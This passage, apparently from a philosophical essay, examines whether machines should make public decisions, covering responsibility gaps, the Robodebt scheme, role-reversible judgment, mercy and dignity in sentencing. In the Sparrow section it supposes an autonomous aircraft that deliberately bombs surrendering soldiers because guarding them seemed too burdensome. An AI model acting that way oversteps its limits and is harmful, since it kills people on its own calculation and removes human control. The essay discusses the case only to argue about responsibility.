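The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that acting in the citizens' name requires open discussion in which they can take part. Without it, the second premise might even favor machines. If a decision is ours because it reflects our perspective, a machine with detailed data on every citizen could make decisions that reflect that perspective better than any parliament's do. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", which Harel and Perl mention, a computer questions a single voter, combines his answers with other data and calculates who would have won the election. Dorfman and Harel can't simply object that nobody voted, since they hold that equal participation in democratic procedures has at best instrumental value.

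Volokh would reject the second premise as well. He argues that a friend who chooses a present for me by trying hard to think as I do is still buying it for me, and I am not the author of her choice. A government can't even try to think as its citizens do, because they disagree with one another. He concludes that representatives always act for people and never in their name. If he is right, this kind of argument gives no reason to prefer an official to a program.

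Dorfman and Harel's remark about prison guards offers a better defense than their claim about reflecting a worldview. If the state has no ready-made perspective for a guard to adopt, citizens probably have none on next year's hospital budget either. They form one by arguing about it, and often drop the opinion they started with. Asimov's computer would then be measuring a perspective that didn't yet exist. It might still correctly predict the outcome of the argument, but that would not be deciding for the citizens, just as someone who correctly predicts what I will promise has not made the promise for me.

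On this reading, the argument, like Arendt's, is much stronger for the budget than for the benefit. Citizens have to form a view about hospitals and schools every year, but nobody expects them to form one about the cousin's loan. They could, however, discuss the rules for such cases, and if they settled those rules openly, a program could apply them in the citizens' name about as well as a clerk with a quota. Without such a settlement, the clerk has no better claim than the program to be acting for the public.

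## Responsibility for outcomes

When a benefits office wrongly stops a family's payments, the family will probably ask whose fault it was. A common objection to letting machines make such decisions is that this question may have no answer. A manager can reprimand a careless official and a tribunal can make her explain herself, but reprimanding a program achieves nothing. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be blamed or answer for a harm, but no person meets the conditions for being held responsible.

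### Five meanings of "responsible"

Five meanings of the word matter here, and after a single wrong decision they may point to five different parties.

| Meaning | Who it might be when the payments wrongly stop |
|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The program, whose score triggered the letter |
| Being liable, or having to pay for the harm | The department, which owes the family its money back |
| Being answerable, or having to give reasons | The official in charge of decisions for that district |
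| Being blameworthy | A manager who knew the scores were unreliable and used them anyway |
| Having a duty to see to it that things go right | The head of the office, from now on |

A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. *AI and Responsibility* by Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death and is not to blame for it, but Kiener thinks he still has to answer to the parents. People often demand accountability of public bodies, and this combines several of these meanings because it requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) adds that someone must be entitled to the explanation, so an office that explains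 itself only when it chooses to is not accountable.

Blame has the strictest conditions. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually required both control (the person was free to act differently) and knowledge (she knew what she was doing or could have found out). A clerk therefore isn't to blame for a wrong decision if she relied on a skilfully forged payslip or if her supervisor overruled her. But ignorance doesn't excuse a clerk who never opened the file, because she could have opened it.

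One kind of responsibility can be missing while others remain. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguished five gaps, including a compensation gap, when nobody pays damages, and a culpability gap, when nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also treat the gap as several problems. An insurance fund, for example, could close the compensation gap but leave the culpability gap open.

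### Machines that learn on the job

The modern argument comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), in which Matthias argued that learning machines disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, he wrote, people hold the person who lit it responsible, and if it explodes, they hold the manufacturer responsible. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for using it.

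1. We may justly blame people only for what they could control and foresee.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can control or foresee everything it does.
3. Therefore we cannot justly blame either of them for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine is not a fit object of blame.
5. Therefore there is some harm for which we can justly blame nobody.

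One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the traffic. During a conference, it may learn that idle lifts should wait on the 34th floor, which it then has to unlearn afterwards. Because it learns by trial and error, it will inevitably make some mistakes, even if the engineers have done everything right. If it leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and he misses an expensive meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

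The second premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody could foresee that this executive would miss this meeting, but the manufacturer could foresee that somebody would wait too long. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a single case. But blame doesn't usually require that much foresight. We blame a drunk driver who hits someone, even though he had no idea whom he would hit. We can likewise blame a minister who knows that a program wrongly flags one family in fifty, if that is too many. If the program is as accurate as anyone could reasonably make it, the remaining errors look more like accidents, which also happen in offices without computers.

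An office can also stop its program from learning once training ends, and test it before use. This prevents the changes that worried Matthias most, though the office may still be unable to interpret what the program has learned.

### A weapon that chooses its targets

Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them, rather than return the decisions to people. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar gap in responsibility to argue for prohibiting autonomous weapons. He imagined a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

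1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't justly bear it if the weapon makes its own choices, just as parents can't for what their grown-up children do.
3. The officer who sent the weapon can't, because the orders did not determine what it did.
4. The weapon can't, because to hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
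5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier. The child makes real choices that his commander doesn't fully control, but he is too young to be blamed for them. An army could decide that the officer will take the blame, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer. He also doesn't think that having a human approve each attack fully solves the problem. A pilot may approve a target because a computer has marked it as hostile, which leaves the question of who is responsible for the mark.

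Under the first premise, the difficulty of assigning blame becomes a reason not to use the machine. Sparrow defends the premise by saying that the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him, since otherwise we treat him like vermin. A family might similarly argue that if the state takes its rent money, someone should accept responsibility for taking it, which would be an intrinsic argument.

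However, Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that are autonomous in a strong sense. He compared the weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible even if the shell lands in the wrong place. A program that compares deposits with an income limit is like the artillery. The systems that Engin and colleagues describe, which plan and pursue goals, come closer to his aircraft. But an office that used one on its claimants without proper tests and limits would be reckless and could be blamed for that.

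### Rule by nobody and many hands

Long before offices had computers, people complained that they could find nobody responsible. In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt argued that rule by nobody can be so tyrannical because it leaves no one people can even ask to answer for what is happening.

In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson named a related difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson opposed automatically blaming the minister in charge, who may have known little, and also opposed blaming everyone equally, because the worst offenders would then escape the greater blame they deserve. He preferred to judge each official by what she had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her.

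Loi and Spielkamp argue that the accountability problems of AI are mostly of this familiar kind. They describe a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with a program that is unsuitable for some of the posts. Her training was poor, her managers encourage everyone to use the program, and she has no time to read the applications properly. She can honestly explain why she relied on the ranking, but her explanation is inadequate because she doesn't know the program's limits. The managers, who chose the training and the deadlines, may owe the applicants no explanation. A badly designed paper questionnaire could cause the same problem without any machine learning.

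In the introduction to *Algorithmic Rule*, their book about Swedish public administration, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) write that one could call all bureaucracy an algorithm, since it turns fixed rules into decisions. They still think code adds something new, because offices can scale it up until nobody can follow it.

A program also removes people who might have refused. Arendt pointed out that a court doesn't acquit a man because he was only a cog in a machine, but asks why he became one and why he remained one. In an office of clerks, a court could ask every clerk this question. If a program does their work, the court can ask only the people who ordered, built and approved it. This may make blame easier to assign, because fewer people are involved, but fewer people also see the families' letters and have a chance to object.

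### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income over the year, which could produce debts they didn't owe. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed a benefit. Her average over 26 fortnights is A$1,000, so the program assumes she earned that much in each fortnight for which she reported no income. Unless she can find her old payslips, she now has a debt. Officials used to look into such mismatches themselves, often by asking the employer, but from 2015 the government left most of that work to the recipients.

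In a 2021 judgment, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid roughly A$751 million. According to SBS, the scheme left some people hungry or in extreme debt, and some died by suicide.

The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported that Murphy called the affair a "massive failure of public administration". He thought it should have been obvious that many recipients have no steady income. But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation.

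Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to testify, and reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings about him. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, had done nothing of substance when she received information that pointed to its illegality. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had together broken the service's code of conduct 97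 times.

Compensation came in two rounds. In the 2021 settlement, the government paid A$112 million, mostly as interest on money it had wrongly collected. It also gave up invalid debts and agreed that the court should declare some of its decisions invalid (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures of the Robodebt system*). The larger sum in the newspaper's headline included refunds and cancelled debts. The settlement came before the Royal Commission's evidence, and the claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) lists the new settlement at A$548.5 million.

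The court approved the robodebt settlement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. It provides A$475 million for the victims, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the scheme. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, there are about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

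Robodebt is a poor example of the gap Matthias described. The program did not learn, and anyone could have checked its arithmetic on paper. Ministers and senior officials chose the rule, could stop it, and had lawyers who could tell them what was wrong with it. Control and knowledge were both available, though not every official had both. Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in her statement as attorney-general, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, and blamed the previous government's policies. She had a political interest in saying so, but she was right to blame people and their policies, not a computer. Vinge and Fjaestad similarly think most AI scandals were failures of institutions that were not ready for the technology.

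For years, though, the people who received the debt notices couldn't tell who had decided what. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a gap defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Robodebt's gap was epistemic in the ordinary sense, because people were to blame but it took an inquiry with legal powers to identify them.

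Requiring a human decision would not necessarily have prevented the harm. An official instructed to average income would have sent the student the same letter. But officials who phoned employers would often have found that the debts were wrong. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, noticed the problem and warned her superiors in 2017, yet the scheme continued for more than two years. Robodebt therefore supports an instrumental argument for having people look at cases, provided that someone listens to them. It gives much less support to the idea that we can blame someone only when a human makes the decision.

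### Denying the gap

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the problem does not exist. Danaher summarizes his argument as two cases. If we can trace a harm back to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit object of blame either, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that a harm may be blameless, and that if it isn't, the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think we should worry instead about whether people have built machines with an acceptable level of risk.

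According to Champagne in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these need to trouble us. Champagne replies that an untroubling gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody, because calling something a gap already implies that something is missing. He may be right about the word, but Königs could drop it and say that some harms have no culprit and that we can live with this, as we do after a storm.

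The storm comparison is unfair to the family because, unlike a storm, the program was somebody's choice. But this supports Tigard more than Matthias, because we can ask whether the choice was reasonable, and either blame the person who made it or accept that the error was an accident. On blame, the critics seem to have the better case, at least for any software a benefits office is likely to buy.

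### Someone to pay and someone to answer

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault. A law could require a benefits office to refund every wrongly stopped payment and compensate the family for late rent, whatever caused the error. The family would know to claim from the office even if a machine had stopped the payment, so this arrangement requires an institution with money but not a human decision-maker.

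Others want someone to take responsibility in advance. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes such proposals for designers and for people who supervise AI systems, including military ones. A minister might declare, before the program starts, that she will answer for every family it harms. Her agreement partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness. But she also needs the power to inspect the program and switch it off, or she will be blamed for harms she has no real control over. Like strict liability, this proposal still leaves the decisions to the machine.

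Kiener replies that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did everything right. He argues that failing to achieve a duty's purpose leaves us with further obligations. A careful driver who killed a child and dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would show contempt for the parents. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care. This differs from strict liability because he may owe them no money and can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

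Kiener thinks that if a self-driving lorry kills someone, many people are answerable, including the engineers, the testers, the officers who checked that it met the rules, and the user. AI therefore leads to an abundance of responsibility, and the difficulty is dealing with it in practice. The problem of many hands returns here, because a family might get six letters, each explaining that the writer did her part properly. To prevent this, the office would have to appoint one person to collect the answers and give the family a complete one.

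Some older evidence suggests that people care more about answers than about blame. In 2021, Lima and colleagues reported two online studies of about 200 Americans each, based on 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, all scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Each participant read eight short cases about bail, four involving an AI program and four a human. The program or human advised a judge in one study and made the decision in the other. Participants then rated statements about eight kinds of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

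| Kind of responsibility | What participants said |
|---|---|
| Having to justify the advice or decision | The highest rating for both AI and humans. AI advisers scored slightly lower than human advisers, with no clear difference between deciders |
| Task, authority, skill, duty to oversee | Clearly higher for humans |
| Causing the outcome | Similar for both, near the middle of the scale |
| Blame, liability | Similar for both, and the lowest ratings |
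| Praise | Higher for human deciders than for AI deciders, with no such difference between advisers |

The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and they answered before chatbots that can write out reasons were widely used. They rated only the adviser or decider, so the studies don't show whether they would have preferred to blame the county or the company that sold the program. They may also have given low ratings for liability because they didn't expect anyone to compensate a defendant. At least 21 US states then paid nothing to people who had been wrongly imprisoned.

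### Choices that nobody wants to make

All these replies assume that a gap would be bad, but Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome. In his view, many moral choices are tragic because two duties conflict, and we wrong someone whichever one we fulfil. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them. Even if she can calculate whom to save, the other patient still has a claim to her help.

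Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or delegate it to someone else. Delegation usually just transfers the suffering to another person. According to a summary of his argument in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, delegating to an algorithm avoids concentrating this suffering on a few people. But this works only if we accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the choice. Danaher does not claim that every responsibility gap is good, and he admits that some systems make tragic choices harder. For example, somebody may have to decide whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers or the pedestrians.

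This admission creates a bigger problem for public decisions than he acknowledges. A budget is full of tragic choices, since money for one hospital ward could have kept a school open. If a machine divides the money, someone still has to tell it how much a school is worth compared with a ward, or decide to let it work this out. That person has made the tragic choice in general terms, without having to look at any particular school.

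Danaher is right that guilt can do more harm than good, and a nurse who has to ration beds every night might reasonably want a rule to decide for her. But members of parliament chose a job that involves making such decisions. Their discomfort may also be useful, because someone who feels bad about closing a school has a reason to look for the money to reopen it. This argument for leaving the choice with them depends on what their discomfort achieves, so it would fail if a machine kept looking for the money too.

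### What a liable institution cannot supply

A well-run institution can provide most of what people want after a wrong decision, even if a machine made it. The institution can refund the people affected, pay damages, appoint someone to explain the decision, and make someone else responsible for preventing a repeat.

Blame doesn't add much to the case for having people decide either. Under the equal-performance assumption, the program wrongly stops as many payments as the officials would, but never out of laziness or dislike of the father. It would be strange to prefer the officials because some of their mistakes would be their own fault. The assumption already includes any benefit from people taking more care when they may be blamed.

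Answerability is harder to hand over. Kiener holds that answering for a decision means giving the reasons one saw in favor of it, not just reporting what caused it. An official can defend the income limit, the choice of program and the way the office tested it. But if the program decided the case, she can't say why she thought this family's payments should stop, because she never thought so. For a benefit with a settled rule, her explanation of the rule may be all the family needs.

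A decision-maker's lack of reasons matters much more when the decision is a prison sentence. A judge who imposes the four-year sentence a program recommends can defend using the program, but she has no reasons of her own for choosing four years over three. Members of parliament who vote for a machine's proposed budget do answer for it at the next election, provided they could have voted against it and understand it well enough to defend it.

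If a daughter lets an app choose her father's care home and he is miserable there, the app's maker may owe him a refund. But he will probably want to hear from her why she thought he would like the place, and she won't have an answer.

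## Being judged by another person

A man facing prison may want his judge to explain why she decided as she did. Some lawyers and philosophers think a court owes him this and more, even if a program would have given him the same sentence. Their arguments begin with the defendant rather than the citizens in whose name the court acts. They also revive an old debate about whether fixed rules or a wise person should decide particular cases.

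### Law, equity and the ruler's judgment

In Plato's *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea complains that no law can command what is best for everyone, because people differ and human affairs are always changing. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who won't let anyone act against his orders or even ask him a question. If a doctor left written instructions before a journey, then came home early and found the patient's condition changed, it would be absurd for him to insist on what he wrote. The visitor therefore thinks a ruler with real knowledge may overrule the laws.

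This is a weaker case against automated sentencing than it looks, though a program that applies fixed rules does resemble the stubborn man. The visitor says cities need general laws because no lawgiver could sit beside each person for life and tell him exactly what to do. A computer might come close to that. If knowledge gives someone the right to set the law aside, a machine that knew more than any judge would have the better claim. The visitor also wants cities to keep strictly to their written laws, because truly expert rulers hardly ever appear, and that doesn't help the case for human judges either.

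Aristotle asks in Book III of *Politics* whether the best man or the best laws should rule. He sets out the view that whoever wants a man to rule adds a wild beast to the government, since desire and anger corrupt even good rulers, while law is reason without desire. He notes that sick doctors call in other doctors because they can't trust their judgment about themselves. A program has no anger and no relatives on trial, so this praise of law applies to it fairly well. But Aristotle also accepts that officials have to use their own judgment to settle matters the laws leave open.

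In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10), Aristotle describes equity as the correction of a law where its general wording gives the wrong result. Laws have to be written in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is right every time. In such a case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

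Both supporters and opponents of reserving judgment to humans can cite Aristotle's account of equity. Supporters can argue that someone must adapt the law to particular cases, but nothing in the account shows that only a human can do so. Under the equal-performance assumption, the machine adapts the law exactly when a wise judge would, so a reason to prefer the human judge must come from something other than the quality of her decisions.

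### More than a member of a class

One candidate is that a court should treat each person as an individual. Applied to software that predicts crime, the argument goes like this.

1. A sentence should respond to what this man did and what he is like.
2. A risk score reports how often people who resemble him went on to commit crimes.
3. He didn't commit those crimes and may never commit any like them.
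4. A court that adds a year because of the score therefore makes him pay for what other people did.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what people can count. They say human lives are far more complex than the weather, which may reduce to numbers fairly well.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a version of this argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, had rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret and that the score described groups, so he had not received an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, but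 not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. *Fair governance with humans and machines* recounts later research arguing that COMPAS was no fairer than predictions by people with no legal training.

Human judges generalize too. A judge who has sentenced forty drunk drivers will see the forty-first partly in light of the others, and she can't publish her error rate. A language model can read the defendant's letter to the court and his employer's reference, so it doesn't have to rely only on the boxes on a form. If the judge and the model give equal attention to the details of his life, the argument for judging him as an individual no longer favors the judge. It is still a good argument against lengthening anyone's sentence because of what similar people did, and it applies equally to a judge who consults a printed risk table.

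### A judge who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that a human judge also differs from a machine in role-reversibility, the principle that those who judge should be liable to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbor of manslaughter could one day face the same charge before other neighbors. This gives her decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and it makes judgment a form of self-rule, since people who live under the same law take turns applying it. They defend the criminal jury on this ground and say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

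One argument for human judges is that whoever sends a person to prison should be someone who could be sent there too. The argument is intrinsic, meaning that it doesn't depend on whether human judges reach better decisions. A program could impose the same four-year sentence as a judge, but it can't go to prison itself. Aristotle's idea that citizens should take turns ruling and being ruled also fits a criminal court better than a benefits office, because judges are subject to the criminal law they apply.

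But it matters how likely the reversal is. A judge with a large house and a good lawyer runs little risk of being convicted of shoplifting food. If the reversal only has to be legally possible, it may do nothing to make her humane. If the risk has to be real, many judges don't meet the requirement. Jurors meet it more easily, which is perhaps why Brennan-Marquez and Henderson chose them as their main case.

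In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a more basic objection. He thinks role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a machine might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if we want judges to be vulnerable so that they won't be cruel or treat themselves as a ruling class, a machine with no class interests and no taste for cruelty may not need the same restraint, though human judges still would.

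Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that automation can make people freer and more equal. If freedom means not being subject to another person's will, then removing an official's discretion makes people freer. A defendant whose sentence depends on which judge gets his case might well agree. But people still write the machine's instructions and can change them, so he remains subject to the choices of people who never have to see him.

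Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can best answer Afrouzi by insisting on self-rule, which restraint alone doesn't provide. The defendant would then be complaining that something outside the community of people who live under the law has sentenced him. That complaint is serious, but it's close to the argument that public decisions must be the citizens' own act, and his fellow citizens could make the same complaint as well as he could.

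### Giving and hearing reasons

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, starts from a passage in another of Plato's dialogues, the *Laws*, about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and rushes to the next patient. The other treats free people, asks them about their illness, learns from them, and prescribes a treatment only after persuading them to accept it. Tasioulas likens the slaves' doctor to a machine learning system, which also works from many past cases and has no theory of health.

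Tasioulas considers judges in appeal courts and a narrow idea of the rule of law, which requires laws to be public, clear and stable, and officials to actually apply them. This standard favors machines, since they don't get tired or take bribes. He argues that they fall short even here, because the rule of law serves a deeper value, respect for people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them.

A losing party needs the real reasons for the decision. Tasioulas describes a system that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow. It may usually have been right, but snow isn't what makes an animal a wolf. A sentencing program might similarly choose a four-year sentence because of some feature that has nothing to do with guilt, and another program might then write a fine legal justification for it. Tasioulas calls such a justification "fool's gold" if it played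 no part in producing the decision. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that even if a program accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its output would lack the rationale that a valid decision needs.

Tasioulas thinks two things would still be missing if engineers solved this problem and the stated reasons really produced the sentence. One is a judge who can answer for the sentence to the man who serves it, because she has committed herself to the law and to this application of it, whereas the designers can answer only for the system in general. The other is reciprocity between judge and defendant, because both are trying to guide their conduct by the same law. At trial he explains why he thinks he followed it, and she can show in her reasons that she took his arguments seriously.

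This describes sentencing better than it describes most appeals. If the law allows anything from two years to six, the defendant has an interest in hearing why the judge chose four, and in having had a chance to change the judge's mind.

Critics will say that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges may decide by instinct and look for reasons later, and a guilty plea can take three minutes. He replies that human courts could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. This is a modest defense, and it may not much comfort defendants whose hearings last three minutes.

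The argument also depends on Tasioulas's claim that present systems, and even the more general ones that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, can't stand back from their goals and commit themselves to a law. But the equal-performance assumption implies that the machine has good judgment about ends. Something that can judge whether a law is worth following, and then follow it for that reason, is already close to making a commitment. Tasioulas is more convincing about what a court owes the defendant than about the claim that only humans could ever provide it.

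### Mercy

Tasioulas leaves mercy out of that argument, though he has defended it elsewhere. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez make it central to theirs in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that a judge who could have stood in the defendant's place is more able to show it, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. They intend this to hold even if machines become better than people by every measure of results.

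UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a February lecture in which Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject. Unlike justice, which gives people what they deserve, mercy is undeserved by definition, so no legal rule can fully explain it. The summary concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", which is a weaker claim than the 2023 one.

The retreat may be wise, because the stronger claim faces a dilemma. Suppose a judge takes a year off a man's four-year sentence because he is dying or has sincerely repented. Those are reasons, and a machine could respond to them. Tasioulas himself points out that sentencing guidelines can treat repentance as a ground for leniency. But if the judge has no reason, the next man with the same case can fairly complain when he gets the full four years. Kant thought that mercy toward offenders was a grave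 injustice except in a narrow class of cases.

A defender of human judges could say that mercy is like forgiveness, whose value depends on who offers it. If I owe a friend money, a bank's computer might cancel the debt by mistake, but only my friend can forgive it. Similarly, a machine might choose the right prison sentence, but it has no right to punish that it could give up. But the judge has no such right of her own either, and if anyone is giving one up, it is the public. This defense of mercy therefore also relies on the judge's power to act in the citizens' name.

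Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a language model responds to sympathy. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges and a group of students. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

| Who decided | Did precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy? |
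|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | No clear effect | Yes |
| Students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the rules and ignores everything else. In a 2026 sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 applied the correct law every time, while 61 federal judges had done so about half the time.

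These results don't show that machines are incapable of mercy. The war crimes case was an appeal on a legal question, where sympathy for the defendant arguably should not have affected the outcome. Aristotle's admirer of law would say that passion had distorted the judges' decisions. A fair test of mercy would use a decision in which the law permits leniency, such as sentencing, and would check whether the model grants it for good reasons. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post about the first experiment, nevertheless concludes that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them. Posner and Saran had Anthropic's Claude write the post and then edited it lightly.

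### Dignity

Many people would say that it's undignified for a machine to send a person to prison. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, gives a religious basis for this view. According to the note, people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because of their intelligence or achievements. A criminal therefore still has dignity, which a machine doesn't acquire by being clever. The note also repeats Pope Francis's warning against letting algorithms exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change.

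In a speech to the G7 leaders in June 2024, Pope Francis described software that predicts whether a prisoner will offend again, to help judges decide whether to let him serve his sentence at home. Francis said that people can always surprise us, and that a machine can't take that into account.

A prediction can leave room for hope in one way, since a forecast of 60 percent leaves plenty of room for surprise. But hoping that someone will change is different from forecasting it. A judge who suspends a sentence because she thinks the man can decide to stop drinking treats the decision as his, while someone who only predicts his drinking treats it like the weather. This is a good point about how to sentence people, but a human judge who simply follows the prediction misses it as badly as a machine would.

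The Vatican's premise is also not enough to establish its conclusion. Someone may accept, for religious or other reasons, that the man has dignity and still ask why only another being with dignity may sentence him. The usual answers are that a machine treats him only as a statistic, can't exchange reasons with him or can't be merciful. These answers repeat the other arguments and share their weaknesses. The appeal to dignity adds only the sense that being sentenced by a machine is an insult. But people can insult a defendant too, and one who expects contempt from the local judge might prefer a program.

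### The case for the machine

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) proposed a contest in which a program and human judges write opinions on the same cases and expert lawyers evaluate them. (He is not the Volokh who wrote about privatization.) He argues that if the program's opinions regularly win, and engineers can protect it from hackers, we should in principle accept it as a judge. Tasioulas quotes his motto, "consider the output, not the method". Volokh requires the program only to give reasons that support its result, not to explain how it reached it. He regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as useful means to fair and sound decisions, so he sees no loss if a machine makes such decisions without them.

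Volokh's contest has a weakness even on his own terms, because it measures persuasion. A skilled writer can defend either three or five years in prison for the same crime, and a program trained to persuade lawyers might learn to defend plainly wrong sentences. Volokh could add a check on accuracy, but for many sentences there is no independent answer to check against.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more pressing argument, that an algorithm gives the same answer from one day to the next. He develops it with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony in their book *Noise* (2021), whose title refers to unwanted variation between decisions. Tasioulas retells their worst example, from the US asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Sunstein's claim holds for a fixed scoring formula but less reliably for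 a language model, which may answer differently when someone rephrases the question or repeats it. Even so, a language model would be unlikely to produce a gap of 83 percentage points, and that gap is an injustice to the applicants assigned to the stricter judge.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that the state isn't treating them as individuals, and side effects on others. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that he found each ground inadequate. He instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Statisticians call a score calibrated if about 30 in 100 of the people it rates at 30 percent do what it predicts.

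In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq explains why he would review the whole system and not only individual complaints. Suppose a program grades students, and most of the appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If soft-hearted reviewers raise those marks, the appeals produce more errors than they correct.

Huq's proposal works better for bail than for sentencing. After a judge releases someone, we can see whether he returns for trial. A sentence can be calibrated only against the sentences judges used to impose, including their inconsistencies and prejudices. If the system is accurate on average, reviewing it also does little for a man whose record it misread. He wants someone to correct his sentence, and he has a right to that whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

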